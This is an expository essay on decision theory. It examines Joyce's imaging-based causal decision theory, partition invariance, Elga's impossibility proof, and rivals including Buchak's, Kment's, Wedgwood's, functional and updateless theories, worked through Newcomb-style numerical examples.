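Joyce's alternative uses a way of supposing that Lewis called imaging. Imaging on A moves the probability of each world where A is false to the nearest world where A is true, or divides it among several if they are equally near. Worlds where A is true keep their own probability. For causal decision theory, the nearest world must be roughly the one that would have resulted if the agent had done A, with everything her act doesn't influence left unchanged.

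The following table compares this with ordinary conditional probability in Newcomb's problem, for an agent who gives even odds to each act:

| World | Probability | Given that she takes one box | Imaged on taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one, he predicted one | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Takes one, he predicted both | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Takes both, he predicted one | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes both, he predicted both | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

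Conditioning discards the two worlds where she takes both boxes and scales up the probabilities of the remaining worlds in proportion. Imaging moves the 0.45 probability from the last world to the second, because the box would still have been empty if she had taken it alone.

Imaging also handles chancy acts better than conditionals do. Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would have landed if you had bet. Then "if you bet, you would lose $99" and "if you bet, you would lose $100" are both false and have probability 0. Gibbard and Harper's formula therefore gives the bet an expected utility of 0, which makes taking it no worse than declining. Imaging can divide the probability equally between the two results, which gives the bet an expected utility of −99.5.

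Write prob_A for the agent's probabilities after imaging on A. Joyce's proposal is

U(A) = Σ prob_A(E) × U(A and E)

where the value of each combination is

U(A and E) = Σ prob_A(w given E) × des(w)

This second equation is Jeffrey's own, except that prob_A has taken the place of the agent's ordinary probabilities. All three ways of dividing up Newcomb's problem now agree:

| Partition | One box | Both boxes |
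|---|---|---|
| What he predicted | 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000 | 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000 |
| Whether he was right | 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000 | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000 |
| Undivided | 1 × 500,000 = 500,000 | 1 × 501,000 = 501,000 |

Every other partition must agree too, because prob_A(E) × prob_A(w given E) is always prob_A(w) for a world in E.

Joyce says that this is the only way to assign the values, and the proof is short. Choose any E that has some probability after imaging on A. Consider the partition made up of E together with each single world outside E. A single world leaves nothing open, so its value must be des(w). The expected utility of A on this partition is therefore

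prob_A(E) × U(A and E) + Σ prob_A(w) × des(w), summing over the worlds outside E

On the partition made up entirely of single worlds, it is Σ prob_A(w) × des(w) over all worlds. If the two totals are equal, we can subtract the worlds outside E from both, which leaves

prob_A(E) × U(A and E) = Σ prob_A(w) × des(w), summing over the worlds in E

Dividing by prob_A(E) gives Joyce's formula.

The repair secures consistency, but getting the right answer still depends on the agent's causal judgment. Suppose she misjudged which worlds were nearest, and held fixed whether the prediction was right instead of what it was. Imaging would then give 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both on every partition. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* treats Lewis's theory as a form of imaging relative to the dependency hypotheses. The probability of a world on the supposition of A is the average of its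 probabilities given A and each hypothesis K, weighted by the probability of K. Once a follower of Lewis has calculated these probabilities, she can use any partition. So I think the advantage of Joyce's formula is more modest than he suggests. It separates the causal judgment from the choice of partition, but Lewis's theory can do the same after a little rewriting.

### Sobel's and Weirich's alternatives

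Howard Sobel, another causal decision theorist, proved that one can also get invariance while keeping the ordinary probabilities of the states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theorem is that for any partition,

U(A) = Σ prob(S) × U(A given S)

Here the agent first takes S as given and then asks what would happen if she did A. Joyce's agent does these in the opposite order, which can greatly change the individual values. For example, Joyce's formula gives the combination of "both boxes" and "the prediction is right" a value of 1,000, because the opaque box is empty if the predictor correctly predicted that she would take both.

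In Sobel's version, the agent first supposes that the prediction is in fact right, which leaves an even chance that she was predicted to take one box. If she was, taking both would have earned her $1,001,000 and made the prediction wrong. If she was predicted to take both, she would have earned $1,000. So U(both given right) is 501,000. U(both given wrong) is similarly 501,000, and weighting the two by 0.9 and 0.1 gives a total of 501,000. The proof that Joyce's values are the only possible ones thus applies only if the weights are prob_A(E). Sobel uses different weights, which require different values.

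Paul Weirich argued in 1980 that the two parts of such a supposition should be treated differently. Someone considering a bet that Jefferson City is the capital of Missouri may ask what would happen if she made the bet, given that the capital is St. Louis. She takes the state as information and the act as an intervention, so she doesn't imagine a history in which Missouri chose another capital. But she can suppose the single proposition "I bet and the capital is St. Louis" in only one way. Weirich's simpler formula looks like Sobel's, but the encyclopedia describes it as invariant only across partitions whose states are probabilistically independent of the act. To remove this restriction, he uses the probability that the state S would hold if the act A were done, and evaluates A given that this conditional is true.

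Under certain assumptions, these differences don't affect which act the theories rank highest. Gallow shows that the theories of Lewis, Sobel and Joyce agree on the utility of each act if there is always a definite fact about what the chances would be if the agent performed it, imaging follows those chances, and she has no evidence about the future beyond what the chances reflect.

### What the value of "A and E" means

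Weirich's point shows that Joyce's notation is awkward. U(A and E) depends on whether the agent supposes A or E, even though it looks like the utility of a proposition.

Suppose a woman is about to drive to an interview. Let A be "she takes the train" and E be "she arrives on time". She considers two worlds equally likely. In the first, the eight o'clock train is running, and in the nearest world where she takes the train, x, she arrives on time. World x is worth 10. In the second, the line is closed by eight, and in the nearest world where she takes the train, y, she arrives late. The nearest world to the second where she takes the train *and* arrives on time is z, which is further away than y. In z she caught the five o'clock train and is too tired to speak sensibly, so z is worth 0.

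Imaging on A gives x and y a probability of 0.5 each. Conditioning on E then leaves only x, so Joyce's formula gives a value of 10. Imaging on "A and E" in one step gives x and z a probability of 0.5 each, so the value is 5.

Only the first figure, 10, preserves invariance. The expected utility of taking the train is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5y, so using 5 for the on-time case would understate it by 2.5. The formula gives the correct expected utility with 10, but that figure measures how good taking the train would be if it would get her there on time, not how good it would be if she took the train and arrived on time. Jeffrey's des(A and E) has no such ambiguity, because learning A and then E leaves an agent with the same probabilities as learning them together.

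### Whether invariance requires Jeffrey's equation

Joyce also claims, more generally, that any partition-invariant theory of utility must have the form of Jeffrey's equation. As stated, this is false. Suppose the student is very cautious and values each proposition by the worst world in it. Studying is then worth −8 to her, since she might study and fail, and not studying is worth −2. These values don't depend on how she divides the possibilities, because the worst of the worst cases is always the worst case overall. Her rule is therefore partition-invariant, but it doesn't have the form of Jeffrey's equation because it doesn't use probabilities.

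The claim needs the premise that the value of a prospect is the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts. Joyce builds this premise into his definition of partition invariance, and the claim then follows immediately, because a prospect can always be divided into single worlds. He is therefore right about theories of *expected* utility, but invariance can't be used to persuade someone who doesn't already accept averaging to adopt it.

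The philosopher Lara Buchak doesn't accept it. In her risk-weighted theory, an agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the probabilities. If her outcomes are 0, 4, 8 and 12, all equally likely, she values the gamble at 4 × (0.75² + 0.5² + 0.25²) = 3.5, while its expected utility is 6.

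Briggs objected that Buchak's agent loses a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. In the example, someone is deciding whether to buy frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping, which may contain a suspect additive. Someone who maximises expected utility can treat all the cursed cases as one, give it their average value, and ignore the details. For Buchak's agent, the value of the cursed cases may depend on what happens in the cases where the yogurt isn't cursed.

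Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that this is only partly true. Her agent can group outcomes that are next to each other in order of value. Every cursed yogurt in the example is worse than every uncursed one, so the agent can consider the two groups separately. She can't do this with "topping" and "no topping", because some outcomes in each group rank between outcomes in the other. Buchak suggests that this may be to the agent's credit, since the curse is what she ought to be thinking about.

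The gamble with four outcomes shows what each of them has right. The agent can replace both 0 and 4 with 1.67 and the gamble is still worth 3.5 to her. The correct replacement remains 1.67 if the two higher outcomes change, as long as both stay above 4. But she can't find 1.67 by considering 0 and 4 alone, because an even chance of 0 or 4 is worth only 1 to her as a gamble on its own. And if she groups 0 with 8, the correct replacement depends on the other two outcomes. It is 2.67 when they are 4 and 12, but 3.33 when they are 10 and 12.

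Buchak's reply works for the yogurt because someone has already listed the outcomes and ranked them. In a small-world decision the agent hasn't done this, and the groups of outcomes usually overlap in rank, as the toppings do. For example, a well-paid job with bad luck may be worse than a badly paid one with good luck. I therefore think Briggs's objection holds for most of the decisions that worried Joyce. But the objection is about convenience, so Buchak can accept it without conceding that her agent is irrational.

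## One equation for evidential and causal decision theory

Joyce's formula for causal decision theory is Jeffrey's equation with imaged probabilities in place of the agent's ordinary ones. Using conditional probabilities instead gives the evidential rule, so Joyce writes both theories as one equation. If he is right, evidential and causal theorists disagree only about how an agent should suppose that she performs an act.

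### What counts as supposing

A supposition function is any rule that turns an agent's probabilities into the probabilities she has on the supposition that some proposition C is true. Joyce sets three conditions on such a rule:

- The result must be a probability function.
- C must have probability 1.
- Every proposition X must be at least as probable supposing C as "C and X" was beforehand.

The third condition says that supposing C never lowers the probability of a world where C is true. In Newcomb's problem, the agent, with even odds on her two acts, gives probability 0.45 to taking one box with the million inside and 0.05 to taking one box without it. Supposing that she takes one box can't lower either probability. Conditioning and imaging both satisfy this condition, but only conditioning always preserves the original ratio between the probabilities of such worlds.

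The conditions also permit many other rules. The agent has to move the 0.5 probability of taking both boxes onto the worlds where she takes one, but she may divide it among those worlds however she likes. The probability of the million on the supposition that she takes one box could therefore be anything from 0.45 to 0.95, so the conditions can't settle what she should do in Newcomb's problem.

An agent who uses imaging must somehow know which worlds are nearest. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, an online explainer, criticizes philosophers for treating such probabilities as "heaven-sent". Causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, offer a more explicit rule. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, assigns an equation to each variable in the diagram. In the smoking case, one equation determines whether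 a person has the gene, and another determines whether she smokes, given the gene and other influences. To suppose that she smokes, we delete the second equation and set smoking to "yes". The equation for the gene doesn't change, so supposing that she smokes doesn't make the gene more likely.

This procedure meets Joyce's third condition, because the intervention changes nothing for people who would have smoked anyway. But whoever draws the diagram still has to supply the causal judgments.

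### The generalized equation

Given a supposition function, Joyce defines the desirability of X supposing C as

des(X supposing C) = Σ [prob(w and X supposing C) / prob(X supposing C)] × des(w)

This measures how welcome the news of X would be to someone with the opinions the agent has when she supposes C. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, if the agent supposes that she takes one box, she would like to learn that the prediction was right, because the payoff is then 1,000,000 rather than 0. If she supposes that she takes both, she would like to learn that the prediction was wrong, because the payoff is then 1,001,000 rather than 1,000.

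Joyce's rule is to choose an act A only if des(A supposing A) is at least as great as des(B supposing B) for every alternative B. Since A has probability 1 supposing A, the equation reduces to

des(A supposing A) = Σ prob(w supposing A) × des(w)

If she supposes by conditioning, this is Jeffrey's des(A), and she follows the rule by taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If she supposes by imaging, it is the causal theorist's U(A), and she follows the same rule by taking both boxes.

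Joyce concludes that "all value is news value" seen from some epistemic perspective. The causal theorist doesn't need a second kind of value for the results of acts. She values worlds and averages those values as Jeffrey does, but uses the probabilities she gets by imaging on the act.

The word "news" doesn't quite fit here. Once the agent has supposed A, learning A would tell her nothing, so des(A supposing A) is the value of her whole situation on that supposition. Jeffrey's agent can compare two pieces of news from her current standpoint, while a causal theorist compares two situations, each evaluated on a different supposition. The two comparisons agree under conditioning but can differ under imaging.

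Bolker's theorem concerns preferences from a single standpoint, so it doesn't provide a foundation for comparisons of this second kind. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his book, Joyce (1999) describes the lack of an adequate theorem as causal decision theory's main foundational shortcoming, and he supplies one in Bolker's style. Its basic notions are probability and preference, each under a supposition, and with some qualifications it serves both theories. This removes an advantage that evidential theorists seemed to have, but it doesn't give causal theorists one, because the theorem doesn't determine which way of supposing an agent should use when she chooses.

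### Whether Jeffrey's account of desire favours his rule

Someone might object that Joyce has conceded the argument to the evidential theorist. If Jeffrey is right about desire, then des(A) is how desirable act A is. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out, an evidential theorist can then say that rational agents choose the most desirable act available. A causal theorist has to say that rational agents sometimes choose a less desirable one, which sounds odd.

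The textbook leaves it as an exercise whether a causal theorist could adapt this argument, and the generalized equation provides a way to do so. Under imaging, the causal expected utility of an act equals its desirability on the supposition that the agent performs it. So the causal theorist can also say that rational agents choose the most desirable act, provided they assess each act on the supposition that they perform it. Joyce credits Jeffrey with the insight that an agent should evaluate each act from a perspective that takes its performance into account. In Jeffrey's theory des(A) and des(A supposing A) are the same number, so he never had to say which of them guides choice. The objector assumes that des(A) does, but Jeffrey's account of desire doesn't imply this.

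An example from Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* makes the distinction intuitive. Owning a Rolex is good evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. You could therefore welcome the news that you own one and still have no reason to buy one. The example is only an illustration, because an evidential theorist will reply that someone who has checked her bank balance learns nothing about her wealth from buying a watch.

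Joyce's answer shows that a causal theorist can consistently accept Jeffrey's account of desire, but it gives a one-boxer no reason to change her mind. She can agree that desires under a supposition guide choice and insist that conditioning is the right way to suppose. Joyce's only arguments against her are the intuition that one should take both boxes and his view, which he doesn't defend, that a decision rule must take account of what acts cause. He also describes an agent's preferences as what she would rather learn "all things considered", but he doesn't explain why a preference that already takes everything into account should have no influence on what she does.

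### Elga's impossibility proof

A more serious difficulty is that there may be no supposition function that gives a causal theorist everything she wants. Adam Elga shows this in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (*Analysis*, 2022) with two cases adapted from examples by Arif Ahmed.

In both cases an agent can raise her hand or keep it down. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws of nature hold. If D is true, these laws and the state of the world at any one time determine everything that ever happens. The agent thinks D is more likely to be true than false. She is certain that she can't influence whether D is true or what happened in the distant past.

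In the first case, raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. She cares only about being right, which is worth 1, while being wrong is worth 0. It seems obvious that she should endorse D.

In the second case, let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T if she keeps her hand down. This is Newcomb's problem, with H being true in place of the million being in the box. Whether or not H is true, she gets T more by keeping her hand down, so causal theorists think she should keep it down.

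If D is true, she raises her hand exactly when H is true. That rules out two combinations, and letters can stand for the probabilities of the others:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Endorsing D is worth a, the probability that D is true supposing she raises her hand. Denying D is worth d + f, the probability that D is false supposing she keeps it down. The first verdict therefore requires

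d + f < a

In the second case, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. The second verdict requires M(a + b) < Md + T, or a + b − d < T/M. This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so

a + b ≤ d

Since no probability is negative, a ≤ a + b ≤ d ≤ d + f < a, which is impossible. The proof uses only the first two of Joyce's conditions, so it applies to every theory that fits his equation.

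Some numbers show where the conflict comes from. Suppose the agent gives D a probability of 0.9 and even odds to raising her hand. If D is false, H is as likely as not and has nothing to do with her act. She could hold the past fixed when she supposes an act, or she could hold the laws fixed:

| | Value of endorsing D | Value of denying D | Probability of H, hand raised | Probability of H, hand down |
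|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past fixed | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Laws fixed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If she holds the past fixed, she keeps her hand down in the second case, as causal theorists recommend, but she also denies laws of which she is 90% confident. If she holds the laws fixed, she endorses those laws but raises her hand in the second case whenever M is much larger than T.

A causal theorist would like to hold the probabilities of H and D fixed, since the agent can't influence either. Elga shows that this is impossible. If the probability of H is the same whichever act she supposes, then d = a + b. If the same is true of D, then a and e both equal her probability for D. The second row of the first table must add up to 1, so 2a + b + f = 1, and a can't exceed 1/2. But she thinks D is more likely than not, so a must exceed 1/2.

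### Giving up a verdict

One could reject the first verdict by arguing that if determinism is true, her act does influence what the laws are. Some philosophers who regard laws as mere summaries of what happens are sympathetic to this argument, but few people would bet on physics as if their acts influenced the laws.

The second is easier to reject. Evidential theorists already reject it, and a causal theorist could adopt an account of counterfactuals on which the past would have been slightly different if she had acted differently. She might add that intuitions are a poor guide to someone who cares about the state of the world in 1900.

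Kment gives a more principled reason in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. He argues that an agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. She conditions on that assumption and then images on the act. In the numerical example, suppose that if D is false, both acts are compatible with those facts. Endorsing D is then worth 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and denying it about 0.18. In the second case, H has a probability of about 0.91 if she raises her hand and 0.09 if she doesn't, so she should raise it when the prizes are a million and a thousand.

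Kment's procedure meets all three of Joyce's conditions, so it is another instance of the generalized equation. It agrees with causal decision theory when the agent is sure that both acts are compatible with the unaffected facts, and with evidential decision theory when she is sure that those facts determine what she does. This has an awkward consequence in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable, the agent thinks both predictions equally likely, and she becomes convinced that the past and the laws fix the chance of one of her acts at 0.99, then 0.999, and so on. The values of taking one box and taking both stay at 500,000 and 501,000, but when she becomes certain of determinism, they change abruptly to 990,000 and 11,000.

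Kment replies that her probability for the million, conditional on taking one box being compatible with the unaffected facts, also jumps, from 0.5 to 0.99. That explains the discontinuity, but it will reassure only people who already accept his assumption.

### Keeping both verdicts

In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, Joyce denied that such cases are ordinary decisions. If D is true, one of the two acts is impossible for the agent, though she doesn't know which. As Fusco reads him, Joyce concludes that she can ignore the possibility that D is true and choose the act that would be best if D were false.

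Kment gives a strong counterexample to Joyce's reasoning. An agent who is nearly certain that determinism is true must bet for or against it. Betting for it pays $1,000,000 if she is right and costs nothing if she is wrong. Betting against it pays $1 if she is right and costs $1,000,000 if she is wrong. By Joyce's reasoning, she should ignore the case she considers almost certain and bet against determinism.

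The supposition function could instead vary with the decision, so that she holds the laws fixed when she bets on the laws and the past fixed when she bets on the past. This gives both verdicts, but Elga points out that nobody has specified how the function should depend on the decision, and that mixed cases are particularly hard.

Fusco instead denies that the agent evaluates both problems with the same probabilities. The prizes affect what she expects herself to do, and so what she thinks the laws predict. She can become confident that H is true as she moves towards endorsing D in the first problem, and that H is false as she moves towards keeping her hand down in the second. If she faces both bets at once, the prizes add up, and keeping her hand down then dominates only if T is worth more than winning the bet on D.

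The proof needs shared probabilities, as Fusco says, but changing them isn't enough to get the first verdict. She accepts that supposing an act must not change the probability of anything the agent is sure she can't influence. For H, this means that d = a + b, so denying D is worth a + b + f, which is never less than a. In the numerical example, even if the agent has become certain that she will raise her hand, endorsing D is worth 0.9 and denying it is worth 1. To get the first verdict, Fusco would have to let the past vary in that case, and she would then need a supposition function that changes with the decision after all.

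Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory yields both verdicts, but it does not fit Joyce's generalized equation. It scores an act in each state by how far it exceeds a benchmark, such as the average of the available acts, and weights these scores by the probability of the state given the act. In the first case, endorsing D is 1/2 above the average if D is true and 1/2 below if it is false, so she endorses D if she thinks it likely. In the second, keeping her hand down is T/2 above the average in every state. An act's score therefore depends on what else she could have done, whereas in Joyce's equation it depends only on the worlds where she performs the act. Elga and Kment mention apparent counterexamples to the benchmark theory. But a causal theorist who insists on both verdicts and on a single way of supposing has to replace the generalized equation with a theory of this kind.

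### Supposing something other than an act

The equation also helps describe some newer theories that keep expected utility but change what the agent supposes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that the agent's reasoning computes. For each possible output, the agent asks what would happen if the function had that output everywhere it is computed.

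Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins who reason identically in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting is better whatever the twin does, so causal theorists defect. A functional decision theorist supposes that the reasoning she shares with her twin leads to cooperation, so that both cooperate, and she prefers that to both defecting. For a similar reason she takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has modelled her reasoning. But she smokes in the smoking case, because a gene doesn't model anyone's reasoning. Neither the standard evidential rule nor the standard causal rule gives both of these answers.

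Yudkowsky and Soares write that Joyce's 1999 book influenced their theory and that they borrow its representation theorem. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares also defend the theory and describe a problem in which they think the best act is causally dominated.

It is less clear that the theory meets Joyce's conditions. If the function leads to defection, the supposition that it leads to cooperation is mathematically false. It is true in no possible world, so an ordinary probability function over possible worlds can't give it a probability of 1. Arbital acknowledges that nobody has a full account of how to calculate probabilities on such suppositions.

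Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, changes the starting probabilities too. The agent evaluates whole policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation, by the probabilities she had before observing anything. Suppose she is dying in a desert, and a driver who reliably detects lies will rescue her only if she will pay him $1,000 in town. She values her life at $1,000,000. Once she is in town, paying would neither cause nor indicate anything she wants, so she would refuse under both the causal and the evidential rule. The driver foresees this and leaves her behind. Evaluated beforehand, a policy of paying is worth $999,000 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

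One can write updateless decision theory as an instance of Joyce's equation, with a policy as the supposed proposition and the agent's earlier probabilities as prob. The likeness is only formal. Joyce and Jeffrey both assume that an agent should choose by the beliefs she has when she acts, whereas an updateless agent in town pays the driver even though she already knows she is safe.
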